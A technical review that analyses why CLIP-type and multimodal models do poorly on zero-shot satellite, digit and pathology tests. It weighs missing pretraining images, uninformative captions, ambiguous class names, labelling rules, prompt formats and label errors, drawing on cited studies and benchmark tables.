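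How unfamiliar a test's images look is also a poor predictor of a model's accuracy. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP further on ImageNet and measured how its accuracy on 33 other datasets changed from its zero-shot level. The extra training helped less on datasets further from ImageNet, and it reduced accuracy on the most distant ones. The distance between the images alone barely correlated with the change in accuracy (−0.10). The distance between the class names correlated more strongly (−0.61), and the average of the two distances most strongly (−0.76). These distances are from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining data, so they don't measure what was missing from that data. But they suggest that a test's images and class names need to be considered together.

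Son and colleagues also tried to make a trained CLIP model forget a group of domains, since retraining it without them would cost too much. They adjusted the image encoder to keep a small classifier from telling drawings, paintings and other images in one collection from random noise. Accuracy on the collection's sketches dropped from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%, which is about chance. But accuracy on its photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, so the method removed more than knowledge of a drawing style.

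### Images that fine-tuning does not fix

If a kind of image is missing from pretraining, the obvious remedy is to train the model further on labelled images of that kind. Researchers have also developed many methods for cases where only other domains have labels. They train CLIP on several domains, such as photographs, clip art and paintings, and test it on one left out of that training, such as sketches.

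In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) examined how much domain generalization methods depend on what CLIP learned in pretraining. Before any further training, they measured the cosine similarity between each test image and the sentence for its correct class. They called images that scored at least 0.21 "in-pretraining" and those between 0.15 and 0.21 "out-of-pretraining". They discarded images below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because these often had the class name written in the picture.

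| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Best single method (CLIPood) | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The scores are averages over five collections. All ten methods did poorly on the out-of-pretraining images, with accuracies between 45.8% and 57.1%, and four did worse than CLIP with no further training. The bottom row shows that these images are inherently harder, but that a model can learn to classify most of them from labelled examples in the right domain. The best method was 6.3 points below the bottom row's accuracy on the in-pretraining images and 18.7 points below it on the out-of-pretraining images.

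The gap was largest for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On the out-of-pretraining images, CLIP got 4.5% right without further training, 19.9% with CLIPood and 23.1% with the method that did best on these photographs. Accuracy was 83.2% when the training included the same camera locations. Similarly, on EuroSAT, a classifier that uses CLIP's features is accurate once it is trained on labelled satellite images.

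The term "out-of-pretraining" implies more than the experiment measured. A low score means that CLIP matched the image poorly to its class name. This could happen even if the training data contained many similar images, because the model may not have learned the right name for them. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why a score is high or low. Images in which the object was small tended to score lower, for example, which has nothing to do with an unfamiliar domain. The researchers also measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, and this predicted accuracy less well than the match to the class name.

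### The missing experiments on satellite and tissue images

Almost all this evidence concerns sketches, paintings and other renditions. The 2023 study considered a satellite dataset, Functional Map of the World, but left it out, partly because CLIP's accuracy on it was only 12.96%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other domains but leave testing this to future work. Teterwak and colleagues used five collections, which include images from wildlife cameras but no satellite or tissue images.

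The split between natural images and renditions doesn't indirectly test the effect of missing satellite images, handwritten digits or medical patches. The split is based on texture, so the classifiers would probably count a satellite image as natural, and perhaps a tissue patch too. The researchers labelled images that mainly contain text as ambiguous, which might also apply to a picture of a single digit. If so, models trained with and without renditions would have seen about equally few of these images.

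The amounts of data also differ greatly. At least 7.9% of the web images in the 2024 study were clear renditions, or 79,000 per million, while the search of LAION-5B found about 20 satellite images per million. Even if that search missed nine out of ten satellite images, renditions would still be hundreds of times more common. Results from removing part of a common domain may therefore not apply to a domain that was rare from the start.

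A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a few million captioned satellite images and one without, and compare them on EuroSAT. The nearest available evidence comes from RemoteCLIP, a variant of CLIP for aerial and satellite images. In Promponas and colleagues' comparison, its small version did no better on EuroSAT than ordinary CLIP of the same size. If a lack of images taken from above were the whole problem, RemoteCLIP should have done much better. But such images may be too varied to count as one domain, since a sharp aerial photograph of a tennis court looks very little like a 64-pixel satellite image of a field.

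## Captions that do not say what the task asks

A model can be trained on plenty of suitable images and still fail a test because their captions left out the property being tested. A satellite image of farmland might appear on a web page with the caption "the view from space this week". The image may clearly show whether the fields hold annual or permanent crops, but CLIP only has to match it with that caption, which would be the same for either type of crop. More web data would help little if the new captions left out the same things.

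### Photographs that CLIP had already seen

OpenAI searched CLIP's pretraining data for test images. Of the datasets it checked, the largest overlap was with Country211, which tests whether a model can identify which of 211 countries a photograph comes from. The pretraining data contained 21.5% of Country211's images, but this overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

That gain is spread over all the test images, including those CLIP had never seen. If $q$ is the share of images seen in training, then

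$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{unseen}} = q\,(A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}})$$

The share of Country211 photographs that were also in the model's training data was $q = 0.215$, and this overlap raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.2 points. CLIP was therefore only about 0.9 points more accurate on the duplicated photographs than on the rest. The same calculation gives 5 points for the bird species test, where the overlap helped most. OpenAI read the captions of the duplicated Country211 photographs and found that they often didn't mention the location. Bird photographers probably name the species more often, which would explain the larger gain.

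### What people leave out

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such gaps to reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what seems obvious or unimportant. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone posting a picture of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters. Few people captioning a photograph of a match count the spectators or mention things that are absent from the picture.

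To measure this, the researchers searched the 2.3 billion captions of LAION-2B for keywords related to four properties. A search for "right of" also finds "right of way", so they checked 100 hits per property by hand to estimate how many captions described the property. They then took five CLIP-type models trained on LAION and tested them on each property by having them choose between captions. People score about 100% on all four tests.

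| Property | Captions with a keyword | Captions that describe the property | CLIP-type models | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of", "under") | 0.3% | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Number of objects | 8.8% | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Absence ("not") | 0.8% | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 0.9% | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |

The models did best on the property that captions mention most often. Their counting scores are probably too high, though, because the test pictures came from LAION. They scored below chance on absence because they tend to ignore the word "not", and so give a higher score to the caption that names something visible.

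Even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about 2 million captions, which would be plenty for learning to recognise an animal or a tool. Kamath and colleagues argue that these properties are also harder to learn from each example. The word "black" describes a shared colour in pictures of shoes and of a horse, but a picture taken "before" a game looks nothing like one taken "before" an exam. Low frequency and difficulty may both contribute to the poor scores, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

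Some captions describe nothing in the image. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* found no concept shared by caption and image in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M, 16.8% in CC-3M, 17.2% in CC-12M and 36.5% in the Flickr collection YFCC-15M. With the same number of correctly matched examples per concept, from 100 to 10,000, the model trained on CC-12M was 7 to 11 points more accurate than the one trained on YFCC-15M. Mismatched captions may have hurt the YFCC-15M model, but the two collections differ in many other ways.

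These rates understate how much captions omit, since one shared concept is enough for a match. A satellite picture of a river with the caption "river" would count as a match, even though the caption doesn't mention the satellite, the fields or the town.

### More captions and better ones

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale would solve the problem, using 32 CLIP-type models of different sizes trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs. Larger models and datasets did not improve performance on position or on before and after, and they helped very slightly with absence. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding foreign captions translated into English didn't help overall. It raised the score on absence from 11.5% to 15.5% but lowered counting from 43.4% to 23.3%.

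Asking people for the missing information worked much better. The researchers had annotators caption the same 100 everyday photographs under different instructions, then counted how many captions described each property.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From COCO, a standard caption dataset | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| From PixMo, which ask for counts and positions | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
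| Asking for all four properties | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

Annotators could easily describe these things, but mostly did so only when asked. When required to write longer captions, they added only more of the kinds of information they already tended to include.

The researchers couldn't afford to train a model from scratch on such captions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7% with the same amount of ordinary data. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 test images, and the counting examples came from an existing question dataset with its own images, so this is only modest evidence that better captions would fix the problem.

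Some multimodal language models from 2024 did far better on these tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on the position test, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97.0% on the before-and-after test but only 64.7% on the absence test. Their developers have not published the training data, so it's unclear whether better captions were the reason.

### Changing only the captions

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, isolated the effect of captions by keeping the images fixed. They start from a mathematical model in which an image shows a list of properties, such as shape, colour and size. A caption omits some of them and sometimes gets others wrong. Training then minimises a simplified version of CLIP's objective:

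$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x)-f_t(t)\rVert \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f_x(x))+H(f_t(t))\big)$$

Here $f_x(x)$ is the embedding of an image and $f_t(t)$ is the embedding of its caption. The first term is the average distance between the two and should be small. The entropy $H$ measures how widely the embeddings spread out and should be large.

If captions never mention size, their embeddings can't vary with it. An image embedding that varied with size couldn't match its caption's embedding in every pair, so the best solution is for the image encoder to ignore size. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ideal embeddings depend only on the properties that captions report reliably. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this.

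One experiment used real photographs of objects that varied independently in colour, shape, size, camera height and background. The captions mentioned between one and five of these properties. Classifiers trained on the image embeddings could recover the mentioned properties but were poor at recovering the others, even when the classifiers were nonlinear. In a second dataset, where the properties were related to one another, the embeddings retained some information about omitted properties because the mentioned ones gave clues to them.

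This theory predicts that a linear probe should fail when captions don't mention the property a task tests. Probes on CLIP's features do poorly at counting objects and judging distance, as predicted, but they are almost perfect on EuroSAT and MNIST. One possible reason is that the theory gives the embedding exactly as many numbers as there are properties that captions reliably describe, while CLIP's largest models have 768 and can encode more properties. On satellite images and digits, a lack of relevant captions could still explain why CLIP fails to connect good features to the right words.

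### Models trained on satellite images and text

If poor captions are the problem, further training on well-described satellite images should help. Several groups have tried this, with different sources of text.

*RemoteCLIP* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used datasets in which people had marked objects with boxes or outlines, and turned those marks into sentences. The resulting dataset had only 166,000 images. *SkyScript* (Wang, Prabha and colleagues, 2023) matched satellite and aerial images with the OpenStreetMap entries for the same locations, which produced 2.6 million image-text pairs for training SkyCLIP. These entries record details that web captions rarely mention, such as a field's crop or a road's surface.

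Wang and colleagues also continued training a CLIP model on 726,000 satellite and aerial images from LAION-2B, using the original web captions. The table compares the large versions (ViT-L/14) of all these models.

| Model | Additional training data | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | Average of seven satellite tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 41.9% | 66.7% | 53.8% |
| RemoteCLIP | 166,000 images, text from object marks | 27.8% | 74.3% | 50.0% |
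| CLIP with LAION's satellite images | 726,000 pairs, web captions | 54.3% | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| SkyCLIP | 2.6 million pairs, text from map entries | 51.3% | 70.9% | 59.9% |

RemoteCLIP gained almost 8 points on RESISC45 and lost 14 on EuroSAT. Many RESISC45 classes are objects named in RemoteCLIP's training captions, while most EuroSAT classes are types of land cover. But RemoteCLIP's training images also look more like RESISC45's than EuroSAT's, so the difference could come from the images or the captions.

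The EuroSAT gains are smaller than they look. OpenAI got 59.9% from the same CLIP model with its own class names and templates and no additional training, which is higher than every score in that column.

GeoRSCLIP has the most data of these models. Its dataset, RS5M, contains over 5 million images (Huang and Hu, *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, 2026), some of them from LAION and other general web collections (*A Survey on Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, 2025). The large version of GeoRSCLIP scores 71.9% on RESISC45. Ordinary CLIP scores 66.7% in Wang and colleagues' test and 71.6% in OpenAI's, so any gain is too small to distinguish from an effect of the prompts.

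The ranking also depends on which tests researchers choose. SkyCLIP beat RemoteCLIP by 10 points on average in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but RemoteCLIP beat SkyCLIP by more than 5 points on the three tests in *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models Through MLLM and LLM-Based High-Quality Image-Text Dataset* (2025).

### Separating the images from the text

Additional training of this kind adds both new images and new text, so either could raise the score. The two effects can be nearly separated by looking at Wang and colleagues' model, which was trained on LAION's satellite images with the ordinary web captions that supposedly cause the trouble. It achieved two thirds of SkyCLIP's average gain with less than a third as many image-caption pairs, and did slightly better than SkyCLIP on EuroSAT. Ordinary captions therefore seem adequate for broad land types if the model is trained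 on enough relevant images.

Text from map entries was more useful for details. On a test of road surfaces, such as asphalt and gravel, SkyCLIP scored 67.5%, the LAION-trained model 53.4% and ordinary CLIP 42.7%. SkyCLIP also led on roof shapes, 6 points ahead of the LAION-trained model, but was 2 points behind it on road smoothness. These tests are small, with at most 100 images per class.

The small models started from a model already trained on all of LAION-2B, including its satellite images. Training on those images again raised its EuroSAT score from 32.1% to 37.6%, but its average over the seven tests rose by less than a point. The same images may help some models simply by making up a larger share of the training.

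Barzilai, Gigi and colleagues made a similar comparison at Google in *A Recipe for Improving Remote Sensing VLM Zero Shot Generalization* (2025). They continued training one general model on either 3 million satellite and aerial images with their web text or 18 million with captions that Gemini wrote using landmarks from Google Maps. On RESISC45, the web text raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.9%, and Gemini's captions raised it to 68.6%. Gemini's captions helped much more with finding the sentence that describes a given image. On one test of this, they raised the average success rate from 20.3% to 40.1%, while the web text raised it to 24.6%. Detailed captions may prepare a model better for matching detailed sentences than for choosing among short class names, but the two sets of images also differed.

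In another experiment, Barzilai and colleagues removed every image containing any of 89 kinds of landmark from the Gemini-captioned data, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on those 89 kinds. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 21.4%, compared with 25.4% for the model trained on the full data. About two thirds of the improvement came without any training examples of the tested classes. The model must have learned something general about views from above or how people describe them, so missing class names can't explain all of its original error.

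None of these satellite studies changes the captions while keeping the images the same. An experiment on tissue comes closer.

### Models trained on tissue images and text

PLIP and CONCH are CLIP-type models made for pathology. PLIP was trained on about 208,000 image–text pairs, mostly from Twitter, and CONCH on about 1.17 million. *PathoHR* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both with general CLIP on several tests, using one prompt per class. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

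| Test | CLIP | PLIP | CONCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC100K (types of colorectal tissue) | 25.9% | 53.6% | 54.8% |
| DigestPath (tumour or normal) | 20.6% | 79.6% | 83.9% |
| PanNuke (tumour or normal) | 32.2% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| UHU (fine-grained cancer classes) | 33.5% | 37.4% | 35.7% |

Most of the gains are much larger than those on satellite images. However, the comparison favours the pathology models, because the researchers first fine-tuned them on a small pathology dataset called ARCH and did not fine-tune CLIP on it.

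CLIP's scores on the two-class tests are far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Swapping its two answers would give 79.4% on DigestPath, about the same as PLIP, and 67.8% on PanNuke, better than both pathology models. CLIP could evidently separate much of the tumour tissue from normal tissue but matched the words to the wrong classes. Specialised text could fix that without improving the image features.

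Huang and colleagues also trained a model on ARCH. For each caption, GPT-4 wrote additional text about the appearance of the tissue, possible causes, symptoms and the basis for a diagnosis. The model averaged 73.8% on six tests with this text and 62.9% without it. The photographs were the same in both cases, so this is the most direct evidence that richer text helps on tissue images. However, GPT-4 may have added medical knowledge that the images don't show, so the gain may not come from better descriptions of them.

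KEEP, a newer pathology model, also learns from a graph of how diseases relate to one another. According to *Knowledge-enhanced Pretraining for Vision-language Pathology Foundation Model on Cancer Diagnosis* (2024), this improved its results by an average of 7.3% in outlining tumours and 7.2% in identifying cancer subtypes.

*PathGen-1.6M* (2024) used several AI models together to generate 1.6 million image–text pairs from microscope slides, and trained PathGen-CLIP on them along with existing datasets.

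These newer models still do poorly on whole slides. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pathology and biomedical models on CAMELYON16, a test of whether a lymph node contains metastatic cancer. PLIP scored 56.1%, CONCH 57.8%, PathGen-CLIP 60.4% and KEEP 63.3%. About 60% of the slides contain no cancer, so always answering "no" would do about as well. A slide is harder to classify than a single patch because the tumour may cover only a tiny part of it, and the models were tested on an average of each slide's patches.

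### Sensitivity to wording and scanners

Even after specialised training, these models do not interpret medical language reliably. Cheng and colleagues kept the slides fixed and changed only the description of each diagnosis. Six pathologists checked that the versions, such as "metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node" and "nodal metastatic carcinoma", meant the same thing.

On CAMELYON17, which has four stages of lymph-node disease, CONCH scored 62.9% with the standard description but averaged 32.3% with a randomly chosen alternative. Averaging the embeddings of nine descriptions raised MUSK's accuracy from 27.2% to about 60% but lowered PathGen-CLIP's from 29.8% to about 8%, although the same method usually improves CLIP on everyday photographs.

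Such large swings may reflect a change in which class the model predicts by default. CONCH reached 62.9% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.20, a measure that weights all four classes equally. It would get about the same macro-F1 by putting every slide in the most common class. The researchers also used the test labels to choose the best way of combining patches for each model, so the accuracies are optimistic. The swings remained when they used a fixed method.

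PathoHR tests whether a model ranks a correct caption above an altered one. When the researchers deleted important terms naming tissues or structures, CLIP scored 70.7%, PLIP 66.8% and CONCH 65.3%. PLIP did worse than CLIP even though the researchers had used PLIP to pick the terms. Two other pathology models, QuiltNet and MI-Zero, did better than CLIP. Training on pathology text can therefore improve diagnosis from short labels without making a model more sensitive to the meaning of a full sentence.

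Performance can also depend on which hospital the images come from. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP on tumour and normal patches from five hospitals, using the same two prompts throughout. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one. Three hospitals used the same scanner. AUC was about 0.25 lower at the fourth, which used a different scanner, and slightly higher at the fifth, which used yet another. By standard measures, images from both of these hospitals differed greatly from the reference images, so visual difference alone did not predict where the model would fail.

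## Ambiguous class names and labels

A zero-shot classifier is given only the name of each class, so it can recognise what an image shows and still give an answthat counts as wrong. The name may have several meanings, be much rarer than another name for the same thing, or leave the boundary between two classes unclear. The people who made the test may also have labelled the images by a rule that no class name conveys. Such errors are partly due to the test, and better wording should eliminate some of them.

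### Names with several meanings

ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and CLIP's text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word "crane" alone. In a test of pet breeds, "boxer" means a dog, but without context it could just as well mean an athlete. Radford and colleagues, who give both examples, found that adding "a type of pet" to the prompt template worked well on that test.

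This problem hardly affects the tests on which CLIP does worst. "River", "seven" and "tumour" each have one main meaning.

### Rare names and common synonyms

ImageNet also has a class called "cash machine", which most people call an ATM. Parashar and colleagues found "ATM" about ten times as often as "cash machine" in LAION's captions. They had collected synonyms for each class to count concepts, and they put the most common one into OpenAI's templates. The table shows the results for a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) trained on LAION-400M.

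| Prompt | EuroSAT | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 28.6% | 57.0% |
| "a photo of" and the class name | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| OpenAI's templates | 51.5% | 62.6% |
| OpenAI's templates with the most common synonym | 57.5% | 66.0% |

Synonyms raised accuracy by 6.0 points on EuroSAT, 8.6 on flowers and only 0.7 on ImageNet. The EuroSAT gain came entirely from the rare classes, while accuracy on the others fell by 0.7 points. With a model trained on LAION-2B, the rare classes gained 20.6 points and the others lost 2.4. A more common name evidently helps when the official one is unusual, but may do slight harm otherwise.

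A poorly chosen synonym for a class name can greatly reduce accuracy. For "tiger", ChatGPT suggested "big cat", which CLIP could easily confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat". Parashar and colleagues therefore dropped any synonym whose embedding was closer to another class's name than to its own class's name. This filter raised accuracy from 50.5% to 63.6% on ImageNet and from 39.9% to 88.8% on pets.

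### Descriptions and learned prompts

A user can explain a class name instead of replacing it. The DCLIP method has a language model list visual features of each class and adds them to the prompt, as in "a tiger, which has sharp claws". In Parashar and colleagues' comparison, it scored 36.8% on EuroSAT, practically the same as the plain template of "a photo of" and the class name. Adding the common synonyms raised this to 36.9%. On the four other tests with a DCLIP score, that score also differed from the plain template's by less than a point.

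One possible reason for the EuroSAT result is that a language model describes things as people see them from the ground. Grass blades and fence posts may help identify a pasture in an ordinary photograph, but they are invisible when each pixel covers 10 metres.

Descriptions helped much more when a multimodal language model classified tissue patches. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had Google's MedGemma sort patches of colorectal tissue into nine types, where chance accuracy was 11.1%. The prompt included a line describing how each type looks, such as large, empty, rounded cells for fat. Without these lines, accuracy fell from 38.7% to 20.8% on one set of 1,800 patches and from 39.5% to 22.7% on a set from another clinical centre. CLIP might benefit less from the same text because MedGemma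 has medical training and a full language model to interpret the descriptions.

Learned prompts go further and abandon ordinary words. In CoOp, the best-known method, the input for class $c$ is

$$t_c = [w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_M, \text{name}_c]$$

Each $w$ is a list of numbers that replaces a word in the template. The method adjusts these lists to make the correct class as probable as possible on labelled images, without changing CLIP. The result doesn't have to correspond to any real sentence.

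CoOp is a few-shot method because it needs labelled images, and Kisel and colleagues left learned class representations out of their comparison for this reason. A learned prompt, like a linear probe, amounts to a set of weights fitted to labelled images, so a high score wouldn't show that anyone could have found good wording from the class names alone.

### Names that leave a boundary open

EuroSAT has separate classes for annual and permanent crops. *EuroSAT* (2017), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists fruit orchards, vineyards and olive groves among permanent crops. Someone who knew only the class names might reasonably put a vineyard under annual crops, since it bears fruit once a year. "Pasture" and "herbaceous vegetation" are also hard to separate by name, since pastures consist of herbaceous vegetation.

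*Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* gives the two crop classes as its example of EuroSAT classes that are hard to tell apart without labelled images.

The size of the two crop classes limits how much this confusion can explain. EuroSAT has 27,000 images, with 2,000 to 3,000 in each class, so the two together make up 15% to 22% of the dataset. A model that guessed at random between them and classified everything else perfectly would lose 7 to 11 points of accuracy, while CLIP ViT-L/14 loses 40. A model that guessed at random among four classes, these two plus pasture and herbaceous vegetation, would lose 22 to 33 points, but that assumption is extreme because a person given the four names could surely do better.

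Some of Gemini's mistakes also involve classes with clear names. In the paper's examples, Gemini mistook a river for a forest and a forest for a sea or lake. Both images were a murky blue-green, and Gemini classified them correctly when it also received images made from infrared bands.

### Merging the ambiguous classes

BigEarthNet, another collection of Sentinel-2 images, allows a more direct test of the effect of overlapping classes. Its original list has 43 classes, many of which overlap in meaning, so researchers often use a shorter list of 19. The shorter list combines "continuous urban fabric" and "discontinuous urban fabric" into "urban fabric", and puts "vineyards" and "olive groves" under "permanent crops".

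An image can have several correct labels, so the usual measure is not accuracy but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the correct labels that the model gives. If overlapping names were the main difficulty, the shorter list should raise F1 a lot.

| Gemini 2.5 on ordinary colour images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
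|---|---|---|---|
| 43 classes | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.388 |
| 19 classes | 0.542 | 0.335 | 0.414 |

Using a tidier set of classes raised Gemini's score by only 0.026, and by even less on a subset of 1,000 images, from 0.406 to 0.410. Adding infrared bands raised F1 by about 0.04 with either list of classes, so extra information about the ground helped Gemini more than tidier classes did.

The shorter list still has ambiguous labels. Few people could tell "complex cultivation patterns" from "land principally occupied by agriculture, with significant areas of natural vegetation" in a satellite image. The list also has no classes for airports, ports or burnt areas, so the two tests differ in more than their wording. These differences make the comparison rough, but they would have to hide a very large effect to change the conclusion.

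Most of the loss is in recall. Gemini missed two thirds of the correct labels even with 19 classes, which may partly reflect how many labels it gave. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.27 on the 19-class version, for an F1 of 0.39. It evidently gave far more labels per image, which brought its score close to Gemini's.

### PatchCamelyon's labelling rule

PatchCamelyon's documentation, *PatchCamelyon (PCam)*, defines a positive patch as one with at least one pixel of tumour in its central 32-by-32-pixel region. Tumour elsewhere in the 96-by-96-pixel patch does not affect the label, so a patch labelled negative can still contain tumour.

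A single tumour pixel in the central region makes a patch positive. That region is one ninth of the patch's area, so a patch could consist mostly of tumour and still count as negative. The creators included the outer region because certain neural networks can scan a whole slide more consistently if they learn from patches with real tissue around the centre.

*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset but did not mention the rule, so someone who wrote prompts from the paper alone wouldn't know about it. Stating the rule in the prompt probably wouldn't help CLIP much, since CLIP-type models barely beat chance on captions about position. A user could crop each patch to its centre, but the model would then lose the surrounding tissue and have even fewer pixels.

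A simple calculation suggests how much damage the rule could do. Imagine a model that always knows whether a patch contains any tumour. It gets every positive patch right. It gets a negative patch wrong only if there is tumour outside the centre. If $q$ is the share of negative patches for which this is true, its accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

The rule alone could bring this model down to CLIP's 58.8% only if 82% of the negative patches had tumour outside the centre. That is very unlikely, because about 60% of the slides the patches came from contain no cancer.

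Results from BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers, support this. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) reports that it scored 72.8% on PatchCamelyon without any labelled examples. Its prompts were standard clinical phrases, which presumably don't mention the centre of the patch. It was right 83.6% of the time on the half of the patches where its predictions were most confident. The rule therefore doesn't force a zero-shot model down to near-chance accuracy.

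Labelled examples make the task much easier. Veeling and colleagues trained a small network that treats a patch the same way when it is rotated or mirrored. It reached 89.8%, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary network of about the same size. Both networks could learn from the examples that only the centre of a patch determines its label, information that BiomedCLIP did not have.

The test is also harder than a random sample of patches would be. The dataset's creators used a small neural network to reject some candidates, in a procedure designed to favour difficult patches.

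### How the answer format changes the score

Testers of a multimodal language model must also choose the answer format. Sinhal and colleagues found that this choice can matter more than any of the rewordings above. They kept the images and the descriptions of the nine tissue types the same and changed only the instructions for answering.

The researchers asked MedGemma in one prompt for the three most likely tissue types, each with a probability. In another, they asked for a probability for all nine types and forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. The second prompt lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on about 10,000 patches and by 13.4 points on about 7,000 from another centre. To find out why, they asked in a third prompt for all nine probabilities without forbidding anything. The table compares the three prompts on smaller samples with equal numbers of each tissue type.

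| Answer requested | 1,800 patches | 1,800 patches from another centre |
|---|---|---|
| Three most likely types | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| Nine probabilities | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| Nine probabilities, with no reasoning or chosen answer allowed | 17.8% | 19.6% |

The number of probabilities made no detectable difference to accuracy. Almost all of the loss came from one sentence, the kind programmers often add to make answers easier for software to read. With that sentence in the prompt, MedGemma put about 80% of the patches into a single class and never used two of the nine classes. When the researchers gave it a plain grey image, it assigned a probability of zero to every class.

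The sentence forbids three things at once, so the experiment can't show which one causes the harm. The ban on reasoning is the most likely cause, because MedGemma wrote more than five times as much when reasoning was allowed.

Other models were much less sensitive to the prompt. On the same samples, with unusable answers counted as wrong, switching from three ranked types to the restricted prompt lowered MedGemma's score by more than 20 points and three other models' scores by between 2 and 5 points. A single low score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise the tissue. But MedGemma's best results were still poor. With its better prompt, it almost never correctly identified mucus or the connective tissue around a tumour in the larger of the two full sets.

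The way a tester reads a model's answers can also add errors. Sinhal and colleagues had software search MedGemma's whole answer for the name of a tissue type, and in about 2% of cases the result differed from the label the model had given. Most often, the model's label was "background" but its explanation contained the word "debris", and the software recorded "debris".

Kisel and colleagues found that the test procedure had even larger effects on results for everyday photographs. They gave GPT-4o the same 625 ImageNet images with different sets of options.

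| Options offered to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct class and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The correct class and three that are easy to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

A multiple-choice score therefore depends heavily on which wrong options are offered, and comparing it with CLIP's score on a full list of classes would be misleading. With long lists, models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list. LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, did so for 27% of the images. It scored 43.4% when all of these answers counted as wrong and 52.7% when the researchers matched each one to the closest name on the list.

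### Errors in the labels

A correct prediction can also be counted as an error if the image is mislabeled. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet images from 625 classes, listing every class that appeared in each picture. About 38% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 4.3% showed none. In another 9.6%, the original label was not among the new ones.

The new labels raised the scores of five multimodal language models by 6.0 to 10.8 points. CLIP-type models gained 3 to 4 points, and models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.3. The best ImageNet-trained model, EVA-02, lost 0.1 points, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Models trained on the original labels probably learn the habits and mistakes of the people who made them, which gives them an advantage over zero-shot models when those labels are used for scoring.

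The new scoring is also more generous, because it accepts any of an image's correct labels and counts every answer as correct if the image has no valid label. These changes would raise scores even without any corrections. But the same rules applied to every model, so they can't explain why the multimodal language models gained so much more.

Label errors of this size are unlikely on the specialised tests. If a test contained many random errors, no classifier could agree with its labels almost all the time. A linear probe on CLIP's features agrees with 98.2% of the labels on EuroSAT and 99.2% on MNIST, so random errors can account for only about 2 points on EuroSAT and 1 point on MNIST. The probe might not reveal consistent errors, because it can learn them from the training labels. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* mentions some mislabelled EuroSAT images.

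### How much of each failure belongs to the test

Ambiguous class names and labels explain almost none of the failure on handwritten digits, because the ten names are clear and nearly all the labels are correct. Al-Tahan and colleagues found that number words work better than numerals in prompts, but even with their best prompts, the models were much less accurate than far simpler classifiers.

A reasonable estimate is that ambiguous class names and labels cause between an eighth and a quarter of the error on EuroSAT. Using common synonyms recovered 6.0 of the 48.5 points that the small LAION model had lost, or about an eighth. Guessing between the two crop classes would account for 18% to 28% of the larger CLIP model's error. The share could exceed half only if the names were useless for telling apart all four classes of crops and low vegetation. Two of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 14 points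 apart on EuroSAT with the same class names and labels, so that gap must come from the models.

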